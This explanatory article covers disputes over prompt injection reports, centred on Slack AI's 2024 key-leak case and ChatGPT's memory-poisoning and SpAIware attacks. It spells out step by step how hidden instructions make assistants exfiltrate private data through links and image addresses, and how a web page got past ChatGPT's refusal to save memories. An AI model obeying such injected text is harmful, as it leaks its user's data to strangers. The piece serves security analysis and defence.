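# Vulnerability or intended behavior: disputes over prompt injection reports

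## Prompt injection, security boundaries and the handling of reports

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022 and modeled it on SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The problem mainly concerns AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot, which can search a person's email, files and past conversations and also read material that strangers wrote. Researchers have found dozens of ways for a stranger's text to take over such an assistant. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases Willison listed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

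Vendors refused some reports at first but later changed the product anyway. They closed these reports on the grounds that the product behaved as intended, that the problem was one of model safety, or that the program's rules excluded it. To judge such a refusal, a reader needs to know how the attack works and what the vendor had committed to protect. It also helps to know what the label on a closed report means, since "informative" and "not applicable" mean quite different things.

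### How a stranger's document takes over an assistant

In the mildest form of prompt injection, the user writes the injected text and nobody else is harmed. For example, a user might tell a translation app to write a pirate poem instead of translating, and the app writes one.

Indirect prompt injection puts the attack text in content that the assistant reads for its user, such as a web page, a file or a message. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Their targets included Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. They put instructions in a web page's code comments, where a human reader would not see them, and opened the page beside Bing Chat's sidebar. The model followed the instructions. The team reported that its attack texts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. It did not measure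 success rates, so the paper shows that the attack was possible and easy to write, but not how often it would have worked on ordinary users.

Suppose Dana buys equipment for her company and uses an AI assistant that can search her work files. One file, which only she and her manager can open, records that the company will pay at most $48,000 for a machine. A supplier sends her a quote as a document. At the bottom, in white text on a white page, the supplier has added an instruction for any AI reading the document to look up the buyer's price limit and pass it on. Dana asks her assistant to summarize the quote.

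The assistant's software joins Dana's request and the text of the quote into a single prompt. The model receives this as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of words, and predicts what should come next. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks which words carry Dana's authority. The supplier's white lettering serves only to hide the line from Dana. Microsoft points out in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a plain text file can hold an injection just as well.

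### How the data leaves

So far the supplier has influenced a summary but learned nothing. To learn the figure, the supplier needs an exfiltration channel, which is a way to get data out of Dana's account.

1. The assistant reads the quote, and the hidden line with it.
2. It searches Dana's files for the price limit. The search succeeds because Dana has access to the file and the assistant works with her permissions.
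3. It composes a web address on the supplier's server and adds the figure 48000 to the end of the address.
4. It places that address in its reply to Dana.

If the address is a clickable link, Dana sees only harmless words such as "view the full quote". When she clicks, her browser requests the address from the supplier's server, which logs the whole address, including the figure. The attacker needs her to click, but a model can help persuade her. In one test, Greshake and colleagues told Bing Chat to extract a user's real name without raising suspicion, but gave it no script. A tester played a journalist asking about the weather. The chatbot began asking about work and pen names, and eventually offered a link to a special website with a code "based on your name".

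An image can send the figure to the supplier without Dana clicking anything. Assistants commonly write their replies in Markdown, a simple notation that the application converts into headings, links and pictures. The injected line has the assistant give the supplier's address as the source of a picture. When the reply appears, Dana's browser tries to load the picture and requests that address. The request itself contains the figure, so the attack works even if no picture exists there. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against ChatGPT in October 2023, as Willison records in a collected series of posts (*Prompt injection*, 2025). Rehberger uploaded an image with instructions in its speech bubbles, and ChatGPT put a summary of the earlier conversation into the address of a new image, which Rehberger could then read in his server log.

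Microsoft describes two further channels. An assistant with tools can send the data directly, for instance by writing it to a public code repository. It can also leak a single bit by using or not using a tool whose effects the attacker can observe.

Vendors generally respond by closing the channel, for example by loading images only from approved sites. This works as long as attackers can't use an approved site to collect data. Willison's list *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* (2026) includes two cases where it failed. The email program Superhuman accepted images from a Google domain where Google Forms stores data sent in a web address. Salesforce had approved a domain whose registration had lapsed, and researchers registered it themselves. Both companies fixed the flaw.

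Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. An assistant with all three can leak the data, and removing any one of them stops that kind of theft.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Jailbreaking is an attempt by the user to get past the model's own safety rules, for example to obtain a recipe for napalm. The usual harm is an embarrassing screenshot. In Dana's case the user is the victim rather than the attacker, and the model need not produce anything a safety filter would catch, because looking up a price and formatting a link are ordinary office tasks.

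In March 2024, Willison distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking by how the prompt is assembled. Only prompt injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. He acknowledged considerable overlap, since many chat products enforce their safety rules through instructions in the prompt, which an injection can override. Still, the distinction matters in practice because developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as somebody else's problem. A vendor that sends every report of misbehaving output to a model safety team may treat a data leak the same way. The question of whether such a report concerns security or model safety arose over ChatGPT's memory feature in 2024.

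### The confused deputy

Dana's assistant is an example of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), took the name from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

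Every part did what its programmers had designed it to do. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to specify which one it was using. He added that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, the defense that an assistant behaved as intended does not settle whether it is safe, because a search function and an image display can each work as designed and still form a leak once the same assistant reads strangers' documents.

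Hardy's solution was a system of capabilities, in which a program must present a specific token to open each file. The compiler would then use the customer's token to write the debugging output, and that token does not open the billing file.

### Why the SQL comparison misleads

Prompt injection has no remedy as clean as the one for SQL injection. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned engineers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against drawing conclusions about prompt injection from SQL injection. In an SQL injection, an application pastes a visitor's text into a command written in SQL, the language for querying databases, and the database runs that text as part of the command. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never interprets the text as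 an instruction.

A prompt does not separate instructions from data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model does not inherently distinguish the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's text, because there is "only ever 'next token'". Vendors can train models to favor some instructions and can mark untrusted passages, but the underlying technology still lacks the distinction. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that the risk may never go away entirely. Designers should limit what a fooled model can do, and should not use one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

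The test results available at the time support him. In an October 2025 paper that Willison summarizes, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses with methods that adapt after each failure, and got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking untrusted text, let through 28% of fixed attacks and 99% of automated adaptive ones.

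A vendor can fairly respond to a report by saying that nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection. But that explains only why the model followed the injected instructions in Dana's case. Ordinary code controls whether her browser fetches a picture from an unknown server, and it can block the request every time. After Rehberger reported a data leak through images to Microsoft, the company blocked that route with a fixed rule that does not depend on the model's behavior.

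### What counts as a security boundary

Vendors often respond to reports by citing a security boundary, a separation between parties or data with different levels of trust that the vendor commits to enforcing. *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which Microsoft first published in 2018, defines the idea precisely. One boundary it lists prevents a user from reading or altering another user's data without authorization. Another prevents an unauthorized website from accessing other sites' data.

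Microsoft intends to issue a fix for a reported Windows flaw if the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Otherwise, it considers the flaw for a later version, though it reserves the right to make exceptions. A component counts as a boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one. Microsoft's older *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* gives the example of the window that asks an administrator to approve a change. That window is not a boundary, so a way around it is not a vulnerability.

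A security boundary in this sense is partly a promise by the vendor. "No boundary was crossed" can mean that a separation exists and held, or that the vendor never promised one. In the second case, the statement describes the vendor's policy, and a user may still lose data.

The Windows criteria apply to assistants only by analogy, but the analogy helps locate the disagreement in Dana's case. No boundary inside the prompt separates her request from the supplier's hidden line, and David C is explicit that current models do not enforce one. A boundary does separate the supplier from Dana's private files, because the supplier has no account with her company and no permission to open them. The attack uses the lack of a boundary inside the prompt to get past the one protecting the files, so someone who looks only at the prompt will find no violation.

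### The path of a report

Researchers usually submit findings to a bug bounty program, in which a vendor rewards outsiders for valid reports that fall within a published scope. Many vendors hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run the program, and the platform's analysts often handle triage, the first assessment of whether a report is valid, in scope and urgent. In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, an analyst explains that the triage team sees every report to a managed program, filters out those it finds informative, duplicate or not applicable, and assigns the valid ones to the vendor. A researcher may receive a refusal before anyone who built the product has looked at the evidence. Practice varies after that. According to *HackerOne Process*, a page of GitLab's staff handbook, employees at the software company recheck the platform's validation and decide whether the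 behavior is a feature.

Each closed report has a label called its disposition. The table is based on the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States*, Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* and Intigriti's *Submission Lifecycle* (Intigriti is a third bug bounty platform), and on Google's status descriptions for its own program.

| Disposition | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has fixed the flaw. |
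| Duplicate | Someone reported the flaw earlier, or the vendor already knew of it. |
| Informative, informational | The information is valid but calls for no action, often because the vendor accepts the risk. |
| Not applicable | The report shows no valid security issue, or does not apply to the product. |
| Out of scope | The program's rules exclude this product or this kind of flaw. |
| Won't fix | The security team sees no need to track the issue as a separate security bug. |
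| Working as intended | The product does what its designers meant it to do. |

Vendors concede different things with each of these labels. A vendor that marks a report "informative" may accept every fact in it. "Out of scope" means only that the rules exclude the report, whether or not the flaw is real, which is why Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* tells vendors to cite the exact line of the rules. "Working as intended" usually means the vendor agrees that the attack runs as described but disputes that it is a flaw. The label also affects the researcher, since HackerOne adds seven reputation points for a resolved report and deducts five for one marked not applicable.

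HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* lets a researcher who disagrees with a decision request a review by the platform's mediation team, unless the report has been closed for three months or more. HackerOne told TechTarget that researchers had won 74% of valid mediation requests. That figure excludes requests the company considered invalid, so it does not give the odds for a typical complaint, but it suggests that a first decision is worth contesting when the researcher has a documented case.

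The last step is publication, which a researcher can request on HackerOne once a report is closed. Others post their findings themselves. In November 2025 one researcher wrote on Twitter that Antigravity, Google's coding tool, leaked data through images and that Google had labeled the report intended behavior. Willison noted the same month that Google's bounty page for the tool listed data exfiltration among the known issues the company was working to fix, so the label evidently did not mean that Google wanted to keep the behavior.

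### The attacker's gain

Greshake and colleagues conceded in 2023 that it was a "grey area" whether they had found a new vulnerability, since everyone already knew that prompts steer models. Microsoft answered in 2025 that an injection is a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. Influence on the output is not enough, because all text in a prompt has that effect and is included for that reason.

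One question therefore applies to every such dispute, from Slack AI in 2024 to Copilot in 2026: what can the attacker read, change or do through the assistant that they could not do without it? Greshake and colleagues reasoned this way about one of their own attacks, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. The attack required a developer to import the attacker's software package, which would already let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. The main advantage the injection added was that automated tests would not detect it.

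Without the assistant, Dana's supplier can send her documents but cannot open the file with the price limit. With it, the supplier learns that the company will pay up to $48,000 and can set the next quote accordingly. If the assistant puts the figure in an image address, Dana only has to ask for a summary for the supplier to receive it. If the assistant puts it in a link, she must also click. If the application blocks both routes and the assistant has no other way to send anything out, the supplier can only make the summary misleading. If Dana's manager had already told the supplier the limit, the supplier would gain nothing from the leak, even though the model followed the same hidden instruction.

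## Slack AI and the argument that the behavior was intended

Slack is a workplace messaging service owned by the software company Salesforce. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor told Slack that an employee could use its assistant, Slack AI, to steal text from a colleague's private channel. Slack replied on August 19 that the evidence was insufficient and that the search was behaving as intended. PromptArmor published its account, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, on August 20, and Slack patched the assistant the same day.

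### What Slack AI could read

Slack calls a company's shared account a workspace and divides its conversations into channels. Any member of the workspace, but not a guest, can find, read and join a public channel, and its messages appear in every member's search results. Messages in a private channel appear only in the search results of people an existing member has added to the channel, according to Slack's help page about channels.

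Slack AI lets a member ask a question in ordinary language. It searches for relevant messages, pastes them into a prompt with the question, and has a language model write an answer. In an engineering post, *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private*, Slack said that the assistant fetches messages using the access control list of the person asking, which is the record of what that person may open. It therefore finds only messages that the person could have found with ordinary search. Slack also promised that "only you can see the output".

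The same post promises that customer data never leaves Slack's "trust boundary", by which the engineers meant the infrastructure on which the model runs. Slack hosts the model in a closed environment on Amazon's cloud service, so the company that built the model cannot see or keep customers' messages. This arrangement does not stop one colleague from taking another's data.

### The attack

PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on an API key, a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to an online service.

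1. A developer saves an API key in a private channel that has no other members.
2. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel, remains its only member and posts one message there. The attacker words the message so that a search for the key will find it. The message also directs the model to show an error notice with a link, and to put the real key in the link's address.
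3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search returns both the developer's note and the attacker's message, and both go into one prompt.
4. The model follows the attacker's directions. The developer sees a short error notice and a link that offers to log in again.
5. The developer clicks, which sends the key to the attacker's server.

The attacker does not know the key when writing the message, so the message contains a placeholder that the model replaces with the key from the private channel. The developer does not need to have joined the attacker's channel or know that it exists.

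Slack AI is supposed to cite every message that contributed to an answer, but in this test it cited only the developer's private channel. The attacker's message was also missing from the first page of search results, so a suspicious developer would have had little evidence to investigate.

PromptArmor also tried a phishing version, meant to trick the user into handing over information. A user asked Slack AI to summarize the day's messages from a manager, and the answer included the attacker's login link, which contained no private data. This time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel. PromptArmor inferred that the citations were fairly random. Two examples show that they were unreliable, but not how often they failed.

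Slack extended its AI assistant's search to uploaded files on August 14, the day PromptArmor first wrote to the company. According to Slack's help page on AI search, this covered most file types except images and spreadsheets, and administrators could restrict it. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but it thought a PDF with instructions in hidden white text was highly likely to work as well as a message. The attacker might then not need an account, because an employee could download the file and upload it to Slack in good faith. PromptArmor did not test this attack from outside the company. SC Media asked Salesforce about it for *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* and got no answer.

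PromptArmor also suggested that an attacker might be able to steal any secret without referring to it specifically, but it did not demonstrate this. The message it published named the key to be stolen. PromptArmor based the broader claim on the fact that the developer's query also returned messages about other API keys, which makes the claim plausible.

### The exchange with Slack

PromptArmor's timeline covers the first four dates below, and Slack's own statement supplies the patch.

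- **August 14 (Wednesday):** PromptArmor reports the flaw to Slack.
- **August 15:** Slack asks for more information. PromptArmor sends additional videos and screenshots. It also tells Slack that it intends to publish, given the severity of the flaw and the new file search.
- **August 16:** Slack asks a further question, and PromptArmor replies with clarifications.
- **August 19 (Monday):** Slack replies that it has reviewed the report and finds the evidence insufficient. It explains that the information queried in PromptArmor's first video had been posted to a public channel, and that all members can search public channels whether or not they have joined them. It adds: "This is intended behavior."
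- **August 20:** PromptArmor publishes its account, and Slack deploys a patch.
- **August 21:** Slack publishes a statement.

In its August 19 reply, Slack called the evidence insufficient and the behavior intended. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because the first suggests that the attack may not work, while the second usually implies that it does. Both make sense if Slack believed that the first video showed the assistant retrieving information that was already public, which would be an ordinary search and not a leak.

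Slack was probably judging a different test from the one that later became public. In its reply, Slack said the answer had cited a public channel called #slackaitesting2. In PromptArmor's published demonstration, the answer cited only the private channel, and Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection* names the attacker's channel as #slackaitesting4. PromptArmor's post does not describe the first video, so an outsider cannot check whether Slack interpreted it correctly.

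Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, concluded from the reply that Slack did not yet understand the nature and severity of the problem. He also found the attack "a little hard to follow", even though he was reading a finished write-up. Both explanations may be partly right. A confusing video could have misled Slack's reviewers, but by August 19 they also had the additional videos and PromptArmor's clarifications. The passage PromptArmor quotes from their reply discusses only the first video.

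### The flaw Slack acknowledged

Slack (2024) wrote in its *Slack Security Update* of August 21 that it had investigated a scenario in which, "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an account in the same workspace "could phish users for certain data". It said it had deployed a patch on August 20 and had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. The statement mentions the blog post of August 20 but not the private report of August 14. Slack did not directly confirm to SC Media that it had fixed the flaw PromptArmor described, although the date of the blog post leaves little doubt that it had.

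The flaw that Slack acknowledged is narrower than the one PromptArmor reported. Phishing gets a person to give something away. In PromptArmor's main demonstration, however, the assistant took the key from a private channel and put it in a link. The developer typed nothing into a false page and did not know that the link contained the key. Slack's statement does not mention private channels or the assistant's role in moving the data.

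ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* quotes a fuller version from a spokesperson, in which an attacker could trick another user "into sharing sensitive data by crafting a phishing link". This version is more accurate because it connects the loss of data with the link, but it still describes the user as the one who shares the data. Neither version explains what the patch changed.

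Slack's finding of no unauthorized access is also limited evidence that no data was stolen. The clearest record of a theft would be in the attacker's own server log. Slack's engineers had written that the assistant's search answers are temporary and that Slack does not store them on disk. Slack could still have looked for suspicious messages in public channels, but it may have had no record of any answers that contained stolen data.

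### Two true premises and a missing one

Slack's argument of August 19 can be set out as follows:

1. Every member may search and read public channels, including those the member has not joined.
2. Slack AI searched a public channel on behalf of a member.
3. Therefore nothing improper happened.

The first premise is true, as Slack's help page confirms. The second is also true, and PromptArmor's attack depends on it, since the attacker's message has to reach the prompt. If PromptArmor had complained that the developer could see a message from a channel the developer had never joined, Slack's argument would have answered the complaint.

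But PromptArmor complained that data went the other way, from the developer's private channel to the attacker. *SecAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, also describes the attacker as extracting data from a private channel "they are not a part of". Slack's two premises don't cover what the attacker may receive.

Slack's conclusion also depends on the premise that if an assistant may read every message it retrieves, then whatever it does with those messages is proper. This is false for people as well as programs. A secretary may be allowed to open both the payroll file and the morning's mail, but that does not permit the secretary to send the payroll file to someone because a letter asked for it. Hardy's compiler likewise had permission to write to the billing file that it overwrote.

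Slack intended members to be able to search public channels, but that was only part of the behavior. It had promised that only the person asking would see the answer, so it can hardly have intended part of that answer to reach someone else.

### Permission to read and control over flow

The table shows what each person can actually read at three moments in the attack.

| Moment | Developer: attacker's message | Developer: API key | Attacker: own message | Attacker: API key |
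|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the query | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| After the answer appears | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| After the developer clicks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Slack's reply defended the developer's access to the attacker's message, which nobody had questioned. The attack changes only the attacker's access to the API key. After the developer clicks the link, the attacker has the key but still cannot open the private channel it came from, and Slack's permission settings are unchanged.

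Computer scientists distinguish access control, which determines who may open a file or message, from information-flow control, which determines where the contents may go afterward. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), a survey of three decades of information-flow research, notes that access control restricts the release of information "but not its propagation". They considered giving access only to programs that will not leak what they read, but an access control system has no way to identify those programs. Slack AI would not have been one of them, since anyone who could post in a public channel could influence what it wrote.

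*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a test that an AI assistant's software can apply. Each piece of text is labeled with a list of the people allowed to read it. Only people on both lists may read text that the assistant writes from two sources. The assistant may send text through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is on the text's list.

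Suppose the workspace has 500 members. All 500 may read the attacker's message, but only the developer may read the API key. The answer draws on both, so its permitted readers are:

{all 500 members} ∩ {developer} = {developer}

Showing the answer on the developer's screen passes the test because only the developer will read it, while sending it to the attacker's server fails because the attacker is not on the list. The test doesn't depend on whether the attacker's message looks malicious. The model may still be fooled, and the developer may still see a false error notice, but the key does not reach the attacker.

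Costa and colleagues' default check would have missed the Slack AI leak. They treat replies to the user as harmless by default and run the check just before the assistant uses a tool, for example to send an email. The key left Slack through a link in a reply. They note that software can check replies too where the default is unsuitable. The default is unsuitable whenever a reply can contain a link to an outside server.

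*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses contextual integrity to decide whether data should go somewhere. This is a theory of privacy under which a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it may pass. This approach can handle cases that a fixed list of permitted readers gets wrong, although someone has to work out what the norms are. They are easy to work out in the Slack case. An API key that a developer has stored privately may go back to the developer who asks for it, but no workplace norm allows it to go to a colleague's server without the developer's knowledge.

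Strict control over information flow would have made Slack AI less useful. An employee might ask how to claim expenses, and the assistant might find a private note about last month's trip and a public message linking to the claim form. If the answer draws on the private note, all of it counts as private. The software would then block the link if another company hosts the form, even though the address contains nothing from the note. Sabelfeld and Myers describe this as a general weakness of systems that attach labels while a program runs, because the labels become steadily more restrictive until the results are hard to use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still recommends adding flow labels to access control, and describes controlled exceptions that let software release selected sensitive information.

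Costa and colleagues published their method nine months after the 2024 dispute, so Slack could not have used it. But the distinction behind the method was decades old, and Slack could have used it to recognize that the assistant had moved private data to someone without permission to read it, even without a complete system for preventing every such leak.

### Three versions of the link

Slack described the flaw as phishing. What the assistant did with the link determines whether the assistant gave the attacker anything that an ordinary phishing message would not.

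In the simplest case, the attacker posts a link in a public channel or sends it to the developer, and Slack AI plays no part. The address is the same for everyone, so clicking it does not reveal the key. The attacker still has to build a convincing page and persuade the developer to type the key into it. This is possible on any messaging service that allows links, and a vendor could reasonably close a report that showed nothing more.

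When Slack AI repeats the attacker's link in an answer, as it did in PromptArmor's phishing test, the link appears in response to the developer's own question and seems to come from a tool the employer provides. This could make the deception much more effective, although PromptArmor did not test it on unsuspecting users. The developer still has to enter something on the attacker's page before the attacker learns a secret. Slack's argument is most plausible here, because the link came from a public message that the developer was free to read. A vendor might fairly treat this as a weakness in how the assistant presents its sources.

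When Slack AI adds the API key to the address, a click is enough to send the key to the attacker. The attacker could not have written that link without knowing the key. Only someone with access to the private channel, or a program acting for that person, could add the key to the address. Training employees never to type a password into an unfamiliar page would not help, since the developer does not have to type anything.

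The software could separate the last two cases by allowing a link only if its complete address already appears in a retrieved message. The attacker's fixed login link would pass, but a link with the key added would fail because no message contains that address. The rule would also allow the expenses form that strict flow labels would block.

It would not be perfect, because an attacker could post 16 different links and tell the model to choose one according to the first character of the key. If the key consists of hexadecimal digits, which have 16 possible values, each click would reveal one character. A 32-character key would take 32 clicks, whereas PromptArmor's version of the attack took one.

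### What counts in Slack's favor

The attacker needed an account in the workspace, so only colleagues and anyone who had taken over a colleague's account could carry out the attack. This is a good reason to rate the flaw as less urgent than one that any stranger could use. It does not make the flaw acceptable, because Slack offers private channels so that members can keep things from other members. PromptArmor pointed to earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, Electronic Arts and Twitter as evidence that companies already had reason to worry about such attackers.

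The attack also required the developer to ask a question that would retrieve the attacker's message and then click a link. A leak through an image would have needed no click. PromptArmor showed that the steps worked but did not report how often. If the attacker guessed wrongly about what colleagues would ask, the attack might have taken a long time to succeed.

Slack also had little time, with only four working days between the first report and its reply, and it used two of them to ask questions. PromptArmor praised the security team for responding quickly and trying to understand the issue, and said the whole industry would need time to understand prompt injection. PromptArmor gave Slack only six days before publishing because, it said, customers needed to know about the issue so they could restrict the new file search.

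These points bear on how serious the flaw was and how confident Slack could be that it existed. They would have justified a low severity rating, or a request for one clear recording with the key visible only in a private channel, but they do not support the claim that the product was behaving as intended. Slack itself cited the account requirement and the "very limited" circumstances when it described the flaw in its patch announcement.

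When Slack republished its engineering post in July 2025, it still promised that only the person who asks can see the output (Slack, 2025). By the end of that year, Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) listed protections against prompt injection and a filter on web addresses, as well as the rule that the assistant can read only what the user can. On its help page about AI security, Slack says the filter is meant to prevent phishing. Neither page states when Slack introduced the filter, so it may or may not have been part of the August 2024 patch.

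## ChatGPT's memory and the line between model safety and security

In May 2024, three months before the Slack dispute, Johann Rehberger, who had demonstrated the image leak in ChatGPT in 2023, showed that a stranger's document could make ChatGPT save false entries in its long-term memory. OpenAI closed his report as a model safety issue, a category for unwanted model output that it handles separately from security vulnerabilities. In June, Rehberger showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT send every later conversation to an attacker's server. OpenAI fixed that leak in September 2024, but documents and web pages could still plant memories afterward.

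### False memories from a document

Memory lets ChatGPT carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI introduced it in February 2024 and completed the rollout to free and paying users that September, according to the security news site The Hacker News. To save a memory, the model calls a tool named "bio", and the application stores the text in the user's profile. The application adds saved memories to the hidden instructions at the start of each new conversation. The user sees a small "Memory updated" notice after a save and can click on it to inspect the entry, but the save does not require the user's approval.

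Rehberger tested whether text from a third party could make ChatGPT save a memory. He described three routes in *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

- **A connected document.** Rehberger referred to a Google Doc in a conversation, and ChatGPT saved each bullet point in it as a separate memory. A new conversation then used them.
- **An uploaded image.** Instructions in a picture also produced false memories.
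- **A web page.** ChatGPT fetched the page but at first refused to save anything. Rehberger got past the refusal by having the page ask for a picture and a memory together, which worked two or three times. He also had the page postpone its instruction until a later message from the user, which worked less reliably.

The web page result interested Rehberger because OpenAI might have blocked the memory tool in any conversation that contained outside text. His workarounds showed that it had not, so the protection probably came from the model's behavior. He found no such protection for images or connected documents. A document could also add dozens of memories at once or delete all existing ones. He demonstrated that each route could work but did not measure success rates.

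OpenAI told him it did not consider this a security vulnerability. He wrote that he would like to understand why, since the attack changed data stored in the user's profile and affected all future conversations. In his view, the attack had "nothing to do with 'model safety'".

### Memories that leaked every later conversation

The June report combined false memories with the older image leak. Rehberger demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

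1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that the attacker controls.
2. Instructions in it cause ChatGPT to save a memory. The memory directs the model to include an image from the attacker's server in its replies and to put the conversation into the image's address.
3. The user later starts a new conversation, and the application adds the planted memory to the prompt.
4. The model writes its reply, including an image address that contains the user's message and its own answer.
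5. The application requests the image, and the attacker's server logs the address.

The user has to open the attacker's page only once, and the image can be invisible. Without memory, the same image trick would have leaked only the conversation in which the user opened the page.

Rehberger had already published both parts of the attack, but he kept the combination private until OpenAI released a fix in version 1.2024.247 of the Mac application. He then presented the combined attack at the BSides Vancouver Island conference on September 20. His timeline does not list an outcome for the June report, so it shows that OpenAI fixed the leak but not that the company had changed its mind about false memories.

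### Why the Mac application was exposed

OpenAI had introduced a defense against image leaks in December 2023, eight months after Rehberger first reported them. He worked out how it operated by watching the web application's traffic, as he explains in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. When a reply contained an image, the web application sent the image's address to a service called url_safe on OpenAI's servers. If the service classified the address as unsafe, the application did not load the image.

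OpenAI's server ran the check, but the program on the user's device had to request it and act on the result. The web application did this but the iPhone application did not, and Rehberger warned at the time that OpenAI would have to add the check to each application separately. OpenAI then released the Mac and Android applications in 2024 without it. On a Mac, ChatGPT loaded the attacker's image without calling url_safe.

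Rehberger recommended running the check on the server, where it would protect every application. He guessed that OpenAI had put it in the client because ChatGPT displays a reply while the model is still writing it. Willison (2023) found the design "a bit weird" compared with refusing to load images from outside sites.

Even where the url_safe check ran, it did not block every leak. Rehberger prepared 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, and the check accepted nine of them. He used accepted addresses to leak the word "hi" one letter at a time.

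In September 2024 OpenAI extended url_safe to the Mac and iPhone apps, which closed the exfiltration channel Rehberger had used. The change did not affect the first stage of the attack, and he wrote in the September post that a website or document could still store arbitrary memories.

### The argument from model safety

OpenAI never published its reasons for closing the May report, but its bug bounty rules from April 2023 suggest them. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, the company excluded "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" unless they had an additional, directly verifiable security impact. OpenAI said that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. It asked people to report them through a separate form so its researchers could use the reports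 to improve the model.

Applied to false memories, the argument runs as follows:

1. When a document gets ChatGPT to save a false memory, the model is behaving in an unwanted way.
2. Unwanted model behavior is not a discrete bug that OpenAI can directly fix.
3. A problem that is not a discrete, fixable bug is not a security vulnerability.
4. Therefore the false memory is not a security vulnerability.

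The table separates the steps of the June attack that the model carried out from those that ordinary application code carried out.

| Step | Carried out by | What could reliably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating text in a document as an instruction | The model | No known method |
| Saving the memory to the user's profile | Application code | Asking the user first, or refusing to save once the conversation contains outside text |
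| Adding the memory to later conversations | Application code | Leaving out memories the user has not approved |
| Writing the conversation into an image address | The model | No known method |
| Requesting the image | Application code | Checking the address first |

The first premise describes only part of this process. The model requests that a memory be saved, but application code saves it. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a survey of the author's own exploits, attributes the missing confirmation to a decision by OpenAI. A developer could reverse that decision without retraining the model.

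The second premise is true of the model, and Rehberger agrees that prompt injection has no deterministic fix. But in May he had also recommended that the application stop calling tools automatically once untrusted text enters the conversation, limit how many memories it can save at once, and always ask before deleting them. These are ordinary software changes, as was the September repair, which OpenAI shipped in a numbered release. The Mac leak therefore met the condition OpenAI set when it launched its bounty program, which promised credit for a unique vulnerability that "leads to a code or configuration change" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

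OpenAI later built controls of this kind for memory too. According to *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, by late 2025 ChatGPT could not use memory in a conversation where it had already used a connector, a link to an outside service such as Gmail. Vaughan (2026) describes a setting in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, that stops it from generating memories from sessions that include web content or outside tool output. These controls limit what the application saves after a possible injection, but they do not make the model immune to injection.

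The third premise goes beyond the bounty rules. OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", but they could still be security problems that a different team should handle. The rules also made an exception for verifiable security impact, and anyone could verify a false memory by opening the list of saved memories in ChatGPT's settings. The disagreement is therefore about whether changing a user's stored data counts as a security impact when no data leaks.

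### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of information: confidentiality (private information stays secret), integrity (nobody changes it improperly), and availability (people can use it when they need it). Rehberger arranged his survey around these properties because prompt injection can damage all three.

The May attack damaged integrity by adding false entries to a user's profile, and the June attack also damaged confidentiality. In *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger used a planted memory to attack availability. It made ChatGPT answer every question with a false maintenance notice until the user found and deleted the entry. He noted that OpenAI regarded malicious changes to memory as a safety issue and published this example to argue otherwise.

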